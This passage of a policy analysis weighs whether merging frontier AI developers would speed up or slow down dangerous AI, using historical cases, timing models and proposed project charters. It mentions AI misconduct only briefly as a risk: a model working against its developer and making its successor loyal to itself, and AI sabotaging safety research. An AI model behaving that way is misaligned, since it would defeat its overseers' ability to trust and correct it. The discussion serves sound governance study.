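For frontier AI, this would mean that going from five developers to three might slow progress only a little, while going from two to one could slow it a lot. That last merger would also reduce race pressure the most, so it would remove developers' strongest reason to rush along with their strongest reason to work hard.

The single-firm result is an extrapolation, since the industry never had fewer than three manufacturers. Some of the model's conclusions have also changed. The 2016 draft recommended blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remained, but the published version (Igami and Uetake, 2020) supported a threshold of three. Another study of the same industry, also covered in Haucap and Stiebale's review, found that some of the firms innovated more after the number of manufacturers fell from five to three.

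### Sharing research without a full merger

Fourteen American chip companies formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods, because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each kept its own products and laboratories. The US government paid about half of the $200 million annual budget, and the members lent the consortium more than half of its 400 technical staff.

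*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compares six members of Sematech, the US chip research consortium, with 65 other firms between 1970 and 1993. It finds that membership lowered a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or some $300 million a year across the members. Irwin and Klenow interpreted this as a sign that the companies had stopped duplicating each other's research. If they are right, the members learned as much as before for less money.

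Flamm and Wang re-examined the data behind these numbers in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found reporting errors, including one result a hundred times too large. Many of the supposed chip companies in the sample didn't make chips. When Flamm and Wang added more firms and years, the estimates were still so uncertain that they concluded only that members' spending seemed to have fallen "somewhat". They also pointed out that shared research could increase spending by making other projects worth starting.

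SEMATECH had some of the problems critics expect. It started slowly and changed direction repeatedly in its first years, and three members had left by early 1993, complaining about its new priorities. But the remaining companies kept paying after the government stopped in 1996, so they must have found it useful. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

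SEMATECH's member companies apparently took back the money they saved by sharing research. Members of a joint AI project could do the same, and then sharing wouldn't speed up frontier AI development. But without a fixed budget, the project's researchers would probably want to run more experiments.

### What a dominant laboratory does to everyone else

A single organisation can be very inventive. Bell Labs, the research arm of America's telephone monopoly, employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950, and its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. The monopoly's steady income let them work on basic science without knowing how it would be used.

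But its control of those inventions held other people back. In 1956 the government settled an antitrust case by making the company license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited the 7,820 patents involved. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years. Among start-ups and individual inventors they rose by 32%, compared with about 6% among large, old companies.

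None of the increase came in telecommunications. The Bell companies still bought their equipment from their own manufacturer, so competitors who could use the patents for free had almost no customers. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) confirmed this pattern in the published version.

A joint AI project could have a similar effect. If it kept its methods secret, it would slow outsiders who now learn from published papers and released models. If it published its methods but controlled the chips or the right to train frontier models, outsiders could make little use of those methods at the frontier, though they might build many new applications. Critics therefore have a stronger case that a merger would slow the whole field than that the project itself would be slow.

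### Mergers of AI labs

The closest precedent for merging two frontier labs is Google's decision in April 2023 to combine Google Brain, its own research group, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. Researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. The two groups had been training separate large language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google wanted a single, combined team to catch up with OpenAI.

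Google DeepMind announced its first joint model, Gemini, less than eight months after the merger. The largest version reached the public in February 2024, nearly a year after GPT-4, and performed about as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings in March 2025, as did Gemini 3 that November. Google was still one of the leading developers in 2026, so whatever disruption the merger caused didn't leave it unable to compete.

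The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind was unusually easy. Both groups already worked for the same company and used the same kind of chip, and one chief executive could settle their disputes. Google was also spending far more on AI after ChatGPT, so it might have caught up with OpenAI without merging them. Most importantly, the new lab had a strong competitor to chase. Its record suggests that a merger can work under competitive pressure, but is little evidence of how a merged lab would perform with no rival ahead of it or close behind.

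Meta tried to concentrate talent without merging with another frontier lab. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers from other companies pay packages worth more than $100 million. Several recruits left within weeks, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. It released no new frontier language model before the end of the year, although by then it had the equivalent of roughly a million H100 chips. Money and chips don't guarantee fast progress, but six months is too short to judge a new lab.

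xAI's merger with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 gave the lab a richer parent, not another lab's researchers. About half of its twelve founders had left by then. Later that year Anthropic rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and so gained a large block of chips without having to combine two staffs or agree on who was in charge. A government could do the same on a larger scale by assigning several companies' chips to the best-run lab. That would avoid much of the delay that critics expect from a merger, and with it much of the slowdown that might offset the extra compute.

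### Whether a slow project would be a safer one

Bureaucracy in a merged project might delay dangerous capabilities, but that delay would not necessarily make the project safer. Safety depends partly on how much the project learns before it reaches each new level of capability, and bureaucracy could slow that learning too.

Suppose an efficient project would take 12 months to reach the next dangerous level of capability and could run 10 safety experiments a month, or 120 in all. If bureaucracy halves the pace of everything, the project takes 24 months but still runs only 120 experiments, so it knows no more about its models when it reaches that level. The delay would still help, because governments, independent researchers and companies that need to protect their computer systems would have an extra year to prepare.

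The project could also reach dangerous capabilities with less safety research done. If capability work slows by a fifth and safety work by half, it gets there after 15 months with only 75 safety experiments completed. This could happen if safety researchers had to wait for permission to use the newest model, or if quotas filled their teams with people who lacked the right skills. If the delay came instead from careful review before each training run, and safety research did not slow, the project would take 24 months and complete 240 experiments.

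Slow decisions can be dangerous. If development continues until the members vote to stop it, a council that takes two months to agree will allow two more months of work on a model that its own staff think is unsafe. If every larger training run needs a vote before it can start, the same delay postpones the run instead.

Bureaucratic delay may also come at the wrong time. Merged organisations tend to be most disorganised in their first years, while they choose leaders and combine teams. A joint AI project might therefore lose a year well before its systems became dangerous, then work smoothly through the takeoff period, when extra time would be most valuable. By then AI systems might be doing much of the research, with fewer people to slow it down.

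If a rival stayed outside the project, the project could lose the time it was meant to gain. If it started seven months ahead, roughly the American lead over China, and then moved 30% more slowly than its rival, the rival would catch up in just under two years. The project would then reach the dangerous period without a lead that gave it time for caution.

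## Weighing earlier arrival against a more careful final stretch

A merged project could reach dangerous capabilities sooner and still take longer over the last stretch before superintelligence. Whether that would be a good trade depends mainly on the share of its compute that the project uses to make models more capable. In a three-lab example built on Gan's model, a merger shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 12.5 if that share stays at 50%, and lengthens it if the share falls below 16.7%. The answer also depends on how much a month late in development improves safety compared with a month early on, which nobody has measured.

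### The case for late months

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, would put most of any delay near the end, for two reasons. Going too fast is more dangerous when models are more capable. More capable models can also do more useful work during the delay, on governance and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

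Late risks are also easier to see, because developers can only test systems that already exist. A developer may catch its model doing something plainly wrong, such as trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The AI Futures Project points out that the developer would then want to withdraw that model and wait for a good fix, which is more precise than slowing down in general.

A low research share is a poor way to gain time late in the takeoff period. Progress accelerates so much in Gan's model that the second half of the capability scale takes only three of the 18 months, yet it contains three-quarters of the danger. Cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% adds 12 months to the takeoff period, but by Gan's formula only about one of them falls in the second half of the scale. To gain more time there, a project has to work quickly at first and then stop, or nearly stop.

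### The case for early months

Some preparation takes years however good AI gets, because legislatures have to pass laws, agencies have to hire people who understand the technology, and governments have to negotiate with each other. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could today order companies to slow down with very little setup, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The regime it prefers, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, needs the most preparation because it first requires competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies.

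Progress in basic safety science may also depend more on time than on how capable the models are, as Gan assumes. In Gan's model, if the share of compute for safety is fixed, each month adds the same amount of knowledge throughout the takeoff period. An early pause then works much better than a late one. By Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the catastrophe probability from 75% to 40%, if the stock of chips doesn't grow in the meantime. The same pause halfway up the capability scale cuts it only to 67%, because a quarter of the danger has passed by then and the lab spends the year with a model that could itself cause a catastrophe.

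The late pause would do as well as the early one only if safety research went about four times as fast during it. That could happen if AI did most of the research. The late pause would also look better if the lab could lock the dangerous model away during the pause. But help from the strongest models is useful only if people can trust them. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, partly to delay when AI could sabotage that research.

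Slowing down late can increase the world's risk if a rival doesn't slow down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a second country that starts six months behind and never slows down. A monthly cap on risk and a ban on using recent models for research both slow development mostly in its late stages. With the rival included, these policies lower the leader's own catastrophe probability but raise the world's, because the rival can catch up when models are most dangerous. More generally, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that a pause has to begin before the risk exceeds its limit, last long enough to protect the work that follows, and end before the lead runs out.

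### What pooling does to the takeoff period

Gan doesn't model a merger, so the figures in this part are new calculations from the model's formulas, not results from the paper. In the model, four times the research compute makes progress twice as fast, and each lab's compute quadruples every year. If *n* equal labs pool their compute and spend a share *x* of it on research, the takeoff period in months is

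*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / *nx*)).

One lab with a 50% share takes 18 months. Three labs that pool their compute and keep the same share take about 12.5. At a share of 16.7%, the merged project takes 18 months, the same as the race, because a sixth of the pooled compute equals half of one lab's. At lower shares it is slower than the race. A 7.7% share is the best common rule if labs can accept at most a year's delay. With that share, an unpooled lab takes 30 months and the merged project takes about 22.6. The merged project would have to cut its share to 2.6% to take 30 months.

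| Research share of the merged project | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability if extra safety compute adds nothing | Catastrophe probability if it speeds up learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 85% | 74% |
| 16.7% | 18 | 75% | 57% |
| 7.7% | 22.6 | 65% | 43% |
| 2.6% | 30 | 47% | 26% |

The two probability columns differ in how they treat the project's extra safety compute. The project gives 5% of its compute to safety, as each lab in the race does, but 5% of the pooled compute is three times what one lab uses for safety. The first probability column follows Gan's model, in which learning depends only on the share of compute given to safety, so the extra compute has no effect. The last column treats three times the compute like three times the share, which makes safety research 37% faster under Gan's learning formula.

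On that assumption, a merged project that rushed through in 12.5 months would run about the same risk as the 18-month race. So the objection to pooling is much weaker if safety research is limited by chips rather than time. The benefit of pooling would be smaller, though, if the separate labs already published most of their safety findings.

The formula probably exaggerates the speedup, because it assumes that the racing labs learn nothing from each other. If each lab already got half the benefit of the others' research, a merger at a 50% share would shorten the takeoff period only to about 15.5 months, and the project would break even at a share of 31%.

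Pooling may also bring forward the start of the takeoff period. If the three labs merge well beforehand, tripling the leader's compute saves about four months, assuming effective compute would otherwise grow 24-fold a year. The project then starts with fewer chips than it would have had four months later, so at a 50% share it takes nearly 15 months and finishes about seven months before the race would have.

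With this earlier start, the takeoff period lasts longer than in the race if the research share is below 27%, but it ends later than in the race only if the share is below 13%. Between 13% and 27%, the takeoff period is longer but still ends sooner, and the world has four months less to prepare before it begins.

If safety knowledge builds up as fast before the takeoff period as Gan assumes it does during that period, starting the original race four months sooner would raise its catastrophe probability from 75% to 86%. The table leaves out this increase because it assumes that the merger happens just as the takeoff period begins.

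### Whether a longer lead would get used

Speeding up could make countries race less. Hadshar and Davidson explain the reasoning in Forethought's paper on a single Western project. The further ahead the United States is, the less it has to fear from slowing down later, so moving faster at first can allow it to go more slowly in the final stretch.

Suppose the American lead is seven months and merging the five largest developers adds about five more. The joint project could then pause for nine months and still be ahead. But if China merged its own developers and gained as much, the lead would still be seven months, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities about five months sooner. The world would lose those five months without gaining any extra time for a careful final stretch.

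Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to try harder to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A successful theft could erase the lead at once. They think one project would be easier to guard than several, but thieves would also have more reason to attack it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American merger intended to outrun China might persuade it to start racing.

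The project might also be unable to use its lead to pause. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a government has justified centralising by the need to beat China, it may find stopping politically harder, even though it has more room to stop. Voters who had funded the project to win a race would want to know why it had paused. This is a problem for supporters of pooling, because the argument most likely to win funding for a merger is also the one most likely to prevent a pause.

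A leader's progress also helps the follower. In Gan's two-country model, the follower closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, and at first it gets 81% of its progress this way. When the leader speeds up and the gap widens, the follower speeds up too. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so a country six months behind would need about a year to catch up. A merger might therefore add less to the lead than its extra speed suggests, but whatever lead it has would last longer in a pause.

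The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, shows how supporters hope a merger would work. The leading American company finds signs that its best model is working against it. The government gives the company most of the trailing American developers' compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The company shuts down the suspect model, goes back to an older one and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. Its extra chips keep it ahead of China even though the safer methods are slower.

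This scenario is fiction and its good ending was chosen, so it isn't evidence that the plan would work. It shows a different way to time a merger. The companies stay separate until the danger is visible, so pooling doesn't shorten the years of preparation. But the leader's compute then jumps 2.5-fold at the most dangerous moment, which helps only if the leader uses the increase to be careful.

### Bostrom's argument for speed followed by a pause

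Recent work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early and influential voice on the dangers of advanced AI, supports moving quickly at first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what timing would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

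Waiting may be better still, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. In most of his scenarios, research removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year before AGI. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study, with risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, then more slowly as the easy problems run out.

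In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 16 months if the risk today is 50%, and a little over two years if it is 80%.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker hurry the first phase too. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months. At 80%, hurrying is no longer part of the best plan in this scenario. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that development should move quickly at first and slow down for the final stretch.

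In the model, hurrying makes AI more dangerous. With a starting risk of 50%, five years of ordinary research followed by the 16-month pause would bring the risk down to 20%, while the pause alone would bring it down to 26%. Hurrying still comes out ahead in the model, despite the extra six points of risk, because many people would otherwise die of old age and disease while they waited.

A merger would take away far less than five years of research time, though, and here Bostrom's numbers support the case for pooling. If research reduces the risk by 5% a year, losing four months of it would raise a 20% risk to only about 20.3%. The first four months of a pause would remove nearly a third of the risk. If a merger made possible a pause that otherwise wouldn't happen, it would more than make up for the lost time.

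Bostrom and Gan disagree about the value of early and late months of a pause, mainly because they assume different things about learning. In Gan's model, a late pause matches an early one if safety research goes about four times as fast during the late pause. Bostrom assumes that the first year of a pause removes risk 5 to 11 times as fast as a year before AGI. His basic model also leaves out any danger from the AGI while researchers are studying it. Neither has measurements that would settle the disagreement.

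Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to get a pause is for the front-runner to use up its own lead. This needs no enforcement, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that today's leads are only a few months and that it isn't clear who is ahead. A joint project could have a much longer lead, but if it had no competitors, nothing outside the project would end the pause. He worries that an international body with broad discretion over timing might keep postponing the launch forever.

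Critics object mainly to the values built into the model. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that it ignores future generations and most of what living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. Another complained that the calculation leaves out many of people's preferences. Bostrom replied to the second commenter that he wouldn't endorse the perspective all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it supports no particular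 policy.

Counting future generations changes the answer greatly. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival. In this model, humanity should launch superintelligence once another year of waiting would add as much risk from other threats as it would remove from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

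If AI risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest model is eight months. If other threats had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, minimising the total danger would mean waiting about 29 years. Someone with that goal would see almost no benefit in earlier arrival as such, so the case for a merger would rest entirely on making the last stretch safer.

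### Whether unused chips make later progress abrupt

Another argument for going faster now is that progress may be abrupt after a delay. If developers stop while factories keep making chips, they will have far more compute when they start again. This unused capacity is called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that better algorithms could build up in the same way. Society would also have had less practice with weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause might last until consumer hardware could run a dangerous model, and nobody could control it.

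Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the labs pause research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, their compute quadruples in that time, so research goes twice as fast when it resumes. The takeoff period then takes 11 months instead of 18, and the pause delays its end by only five months. After a two-year pause, the takeoff period takes six and a half months.

The pause is still worth having in this model. With the growth in chips included, a 12-month pause at the start cut the catastrophe probability from 75% to 52%. It would have cut it to 40% if the stock of chips had stayed the same, so the overhang removes about a third of the benefit. The rest remains because the labs keep the safety knowledge they gained during the year.

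An agreed pause between rival countries is harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower could catch a halted leader in 12 months when the pause begins. Two years later, it could do so in under six months because it would have many more chips. Neither country would be closer to superintelligence, but the leader would have less than half as long to react if the follower cheated.

Unlike racing labs, a joint project doesn't have to use every chip it owns. After a year's pause, it could resume at the old pace by cutting its research share from 50% to 12.5%. Each competing lab would be afraid to do that alone. The overhang might also be smaller than the formula implies, since a long pause would probably reduce orders for new chips, though customers would still need some. But Kaplan's finding that algorithms have driven most recent progress suggests that researchers could build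 up an overhang of ideas even if the chip supply stopped growing.

Having separate labs is itself a kind of overhang, since a government could combine their chips at any time and cause a jump in capabilities. An early merger would cause that jump while models were still fairly weak, whereas a merger during the takeoff period, as in *AI 2027*, would cause it when mistakes do the most harm. People who expect an eventual merger therefore have some reason to want it early, even though that leaves less time to prepare.

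### Which estimates decide the answer

The most important estimate is the chance that the joint project would restrain itself. Suppose it either keeps its research share at 50% or cuts it to 7.7%. If extra safety compute adds nothing, the risk of catastrophe is 85% at the higher share and 65% at the lower one, compared with 75% for the race. Merging is then no worse than racing if the chance of restraint is at least about 50%. If restraint meant a share of 2.6%, a 25% chance would be enough.

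Those odds apply only if pooling doesn't bring the takeoff period forward. If it starts four months sooner, the value of early safety research becomes just as important. At the rate Gan assumes, each month removes about 8% of the remaining danger. The project's risk would then be 91% without restraint and 70% with it (again at a share of 7.7%), so the chance of restraint would have to be more than three in four for the merger to break even. At the slower rate in Bostrom's scenario, a month before AGI removes less than half a per cent, and a chance of about three in ten would be enough.

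Several other estimates could also change the answer:

- **Safety research and compute.** If three times the safety compute makes learning 37% faster, and the takeoff period doesn't start sooner, the merger is slightly safer than the race even without restraint.
- **Learning between labs.** The more the separate labs already learn from each other, the less the merger speeds anything up, and the less restraint the project needs.
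- **The response from rivals.** A matching merger abroad could cancel the gain in lead while keeping the earlier arrival.
- **The value of arriving sooner.** For someone who wants today's old and sick to benefit from superintelligence, earlier arrival is partly a good thing. For someone mainly concerned with humanity's long-run survival, it is almost entirely a cost.

All the probabilities come from a scenario in which the race is already very dangerous. If the race were less dangerous, a merger would need different odds of restraint, and the project's willingness to hold back would also be different.

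## Rules proponents propose to keep a joint project from accelerating

Supporters of pooling argue that a joint project would accelerate capabilities only if it could devote all its resources to them, so its founding charter should forbid that. Existing proposals would ban large training runs outside the project, require evidence of safety before each advance, or leave scaling until last. Such rules could more than cancel the speedup from pooling if the members kept to them. But none of the main proposals specifies how much compute the project may use for capability research, and the members could usually lift any limits they set.

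### What each proposal would limit

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) explains how the consortium would set and update the limit on everyone else. The campaign group ControlAI later published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then develop powerful AI under human control. It also includes a joint lab, GUARD, and a ban on competitors.

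Brundage would have companies and countries work together on security first, then on safety, and only then on scaling. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. One suggestion in the online discussion of Forethought's study of a single Western project was a project that does only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies would then compete to turn its models into products. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues differs from all of these because its members would pool their resources to reach the frontier.

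| Proposal | Main limit | Who enforces it | Who could relax it | What could still speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the consortium | Member governments, through cloud companies and chip controls | The consortium | Algorithms, and the consortium's own work |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years | Governments, later international institutions | The governments that agreed to it | Algorithms that need few chips |
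| Brundage | No pooled scaling before security and safety work | The project, with outside testing | The project, with wider consent for major decisions | Everything, once scaling starts |
| Belfield | No larger cluster until a pilot succeeds | The American government | The American government | Each new cluster |
| Pre-training project | Only one project may scale up pre-training | Western governments, presumably | The same governments | Later training by companies |
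| Abecassis and colleagues | None on speed | Nobody | Nobody | The project and its competitors |

### Caps on training compute

The consortium would cap everyone else's training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs, and would block exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't comply. Only the consortium could then build frontier models, so it would decide how far the frontier advanced.

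Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to begin by building models that it can prove safe and that match existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. A project that followed this plan would reach dangerous capabilities much later than today's developers, however many chips it had.

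The cap on outsiders weakens as algorithms improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, slightly more than GPT-4's training used. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same run can achieve what takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. Banning larger runs would probably slow this progress, because fewer people could test their ideas at scale, but wouldn't stop it.

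Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want to lower the threshold of 10^24 FLOP over time. To keep the same capabilities out of reach for three years, the consortium would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if training becomes three times as efficient each year, or 5 × 10^21 if it becomes six times as efficient. At the chip speeds that Berg and Ho assume, 100 H100s need three months for a run of 10^24 FLOP but less than half a day for one of 5 × 10^21. At the lower thresholds, many universities and small firms could train a forbidden model on their own chips, and the run would not appear in the existing cloud company records that Hausenloy and colleagues thought governments could rely on.

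More recent proposals cover much smaller clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it would require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and cover clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster that size would take about a year and a half to reach the 10^24 limit.

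One commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop people from finding better algorithms. The plan tries to address this with a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. To keep the rule narrow, the plan applies it only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not to code that people write. Another commenter replied that the rule still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

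A cap on the size of the project's own training runs would do little to slow the project. Kaplan's data suggest that it could stay at the frontier with small runs and use the rest of its chips for experiments. To limit the project's speed, the charter would have to cap the total compute spent on capability research.

### Approval in stages

Under staged approval, the project has to stop at set points and show that it is safe to continue. Brundage suggests rigorous tests whenever compute or capabilities have grown by a certain amount. If only compute growth triggered tests, the project could improve its algorithms while keeping its training runs the same size, and never be tested.

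Pausing for reviews could cancel the speed a joint project gains by pooling resources. Suppose effective compute grows 24-fold a year, so a single developer quadruples it in 5.2 months. A joint project working twice as fast would take 2.6 months. If it then had to stop capability research for a three-month review after every quadrupling, each stage would take 5.6 months, slightly longer than the single developer needs.

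Reviews would matter even more if AI systems took over the research. At ten times the single developer's speed, the work for each stage would take about two weeks, but the review would still take three months. This protection disappears if researchers are allowed to start on the next model while reviewers examine the last one.

The hard part is deciding how safe a system must be to pass. Miotti wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, rather than regulators to prove them dangerous, and cites nuclear power as a model. The American nuclear regulator lets a reactor raise the cancer risk of people living nearby by at most 0.1%. Brundage proposes public debate about an equivalent limit for AI, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for the next level of capability.

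These limits would have to account for the number of stages. A 1% risk may sound tolerable once, but a project that accepted it at each of 20 stages would run an 18% risk overall. If the limit were one in a million per stage, the overall risk would be one in 50,000.

Nobody can currently measure the risk that precisely. Miotti admits that experts don't know how to demonstrate that advanced AI is safe. If the project applied a strict standard honestly, it might fail the first review and remain stalled at that stage for years. Its members would then be under pressure to accept weaker evidence, and they could do so without changing the charter.

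*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules to ensure that the people in charge hear bad news. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever compute passed a threshold, and whenever they found a worrying capability. They would also have protected channels for disagreeing with their managers. The project would repeatedly assess whether it was on course to control systems smarter than people, and would keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it wasn't. These rules would help cautious leaders stop in time, but leaders determined to continue could still do so.

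The merger could also happen in stages. Brundage imagines one company contributing 1% of its compute, a second matching it, the first raising its share to 3%, and so on. This is meant to spare each company from taking one large risk all at once. It would also spread out the jump in capabilities that would come from combining everyone's chips at the same time.

### Shares reserved for safety

A charter could instead divide the project's compute. The simplest rule is a minimum share for safety research, but that does not prevent acceleration. If the five American developers merged and reserved 30% of their compute for safety, they could still use the other 70% for capabilities, nearly five times the compute OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. To restrain the project, the charter needs to cap the share used for capability research. In the three-lab example, for instance, a cap of one-sixth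 would hold the merged project to the speed of the race.

Even a maximum share restrains the project less as it buys more chips. Suppose the charter limits capability research to 10% of compute and the project's fleet quadruples every year. After a year, that 10% would equal 40% of the original fleet's compute. In Gan's model, the project would double its pace each year without breaking the rule. To hold its research compute steady, it would have to cut the share to 2.5% after one year and 0.6% after two. A limit on the number of chips would be simpler.

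Brundage's plan has no fixed shares, but the order of its steps has a similar effect. In the safety phase, the project would use pooled compute to run automated safety researchers and to have AI systems search each other for flaws. Once scaling began, it could transfer that compute to automated capability research, which Brundage cites as one reason to expect progress to accelerate. The safety phase would therefore delay the acceleration from pooling until models were stronger, but by then the project would have better security and more safety research, as the plan intends.

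Safety research may also be difficult to tell from capability research. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from their own plan, in which the consortium might look for ways to get the same performance from smaller models because people understand those better. Applying the same methods to the largest models could make them much more capable. An accountant could record all of this work as safety research and miss its main effect on the speed of AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium check such findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, but the consortium could still use them itself.

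### Relying on a lead instead of a limit

Belfield's proposed partnership sets no limit on how fast its members can develop AI. They would make most of the world's advanced chips and employ much of the world's AI talent, and Belfield expects the resulting lead to give them time to work on security and safety.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a harmful race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgement, meant as a contribution to an open debate. Speed isn't one of the seven properties, so a project could score well on all of them and still bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

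The partnership would grow in stages. The members would first order enough next-generation chips for a pilot cluster and use it to train a frontier model. If they judged the pilot a success, they would build a larger cluster with the following generation of chips. Later they might absorb the remaining private and national projects and sell the best chips only to the partnership. But the pilot is mainly meant to show that the partnership can train a frontier model, so the project would get more chips for showing it was capable. The pilot could also set an example of careful testing, though the plan doesn't require that for expansion.

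Strict security might slow the project more effectively. To protect its models from foreign governments, the project might have to put researchers in windowless rooms, ban their personal devices and vet their finances and families. Belfield expects rules like these to make recruitment harder and slow research considerably. Like other bureaucratic delays, they could slow safety research as much as capability research.

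The American government would probably make the final decisions. Its allies could object or leave, and some would have leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips. But leaving would mainly affect future supplies. The project could keep using the chips it already had, which might be enough if the dispute came late in the takeoff period.

### A project that only does pre-training

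A pre-training project would assess its models for catastrophic risks but wouldn't sell anything. At least half a dozen companies would adapt the models, build products around them and compete for customers. The main purpose of this split is to limit the project's power by preventing it from charging monopoly prices or using its own products to influence the public. The split would also end the race among Western developers to scale up pre-training, because only one organisation could do it.

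The weakness is that post-training now matters a great deal, so the companies would keep racing there if it were unlimited. Models such as o1 and R1 got much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The proposal could limit post-training separately, as MIRI's proposal does by banning it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's overall training limit. But a strict limit would also leave the companies less to compete on.

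The project itself could also accelerate. The proposal lets it train AI agents for AI research, which could help it improve its next model. It would have no customers of its own, but the companies would want better models from it and could lobby the governments overseeing it. A charter for this kind of project would need to limit its research compute as well as its products.

### Whether the Oxford blueprint adds a racer

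Abecassis and colleagues want their proposed group of middle-sized AI powers to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it. They recommend quick decisions and independent managers to avoid the long negotiations that have held back other international projects. They are committed to responsible development but set no limit on its speed.

The project would start far behind in compute. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if every chip were 2.3 times as fast as an H100, 500,000 of them would provide less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The blueprint's cost projections also look too low now. They put the leading computing cluster of 2028 at about $21 billion, while OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

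However, the project could train a frontier model with a small part of that fleet if its methods were as good as Anthropic's, so its success would depend mostly on researchers. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of those who came home would be leaving American labs, so some of the new project's progress would come at the expense of existing developers.

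The project could still speed up the frontier by trying a different approach. The blueprint recommends betting on new algorithms instead of trying to match American spending. In the earlier example of four unrelated approaches, adding a fifth raises the chance that at least one works from 76% to 83%. If the members released the successful method openly, an option in the blueprint, every other developer could use it.

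The effect on race pressure is less clear, because Gan's and Polborn's models differ on whether an extra competitor makes a race more reckless. Both models describe competitors with a real chance of winning. A project that stayed a year behind would give the leaders little reason to hurry, so the blueprint would add a serious competitor only if it achieved its main goal.

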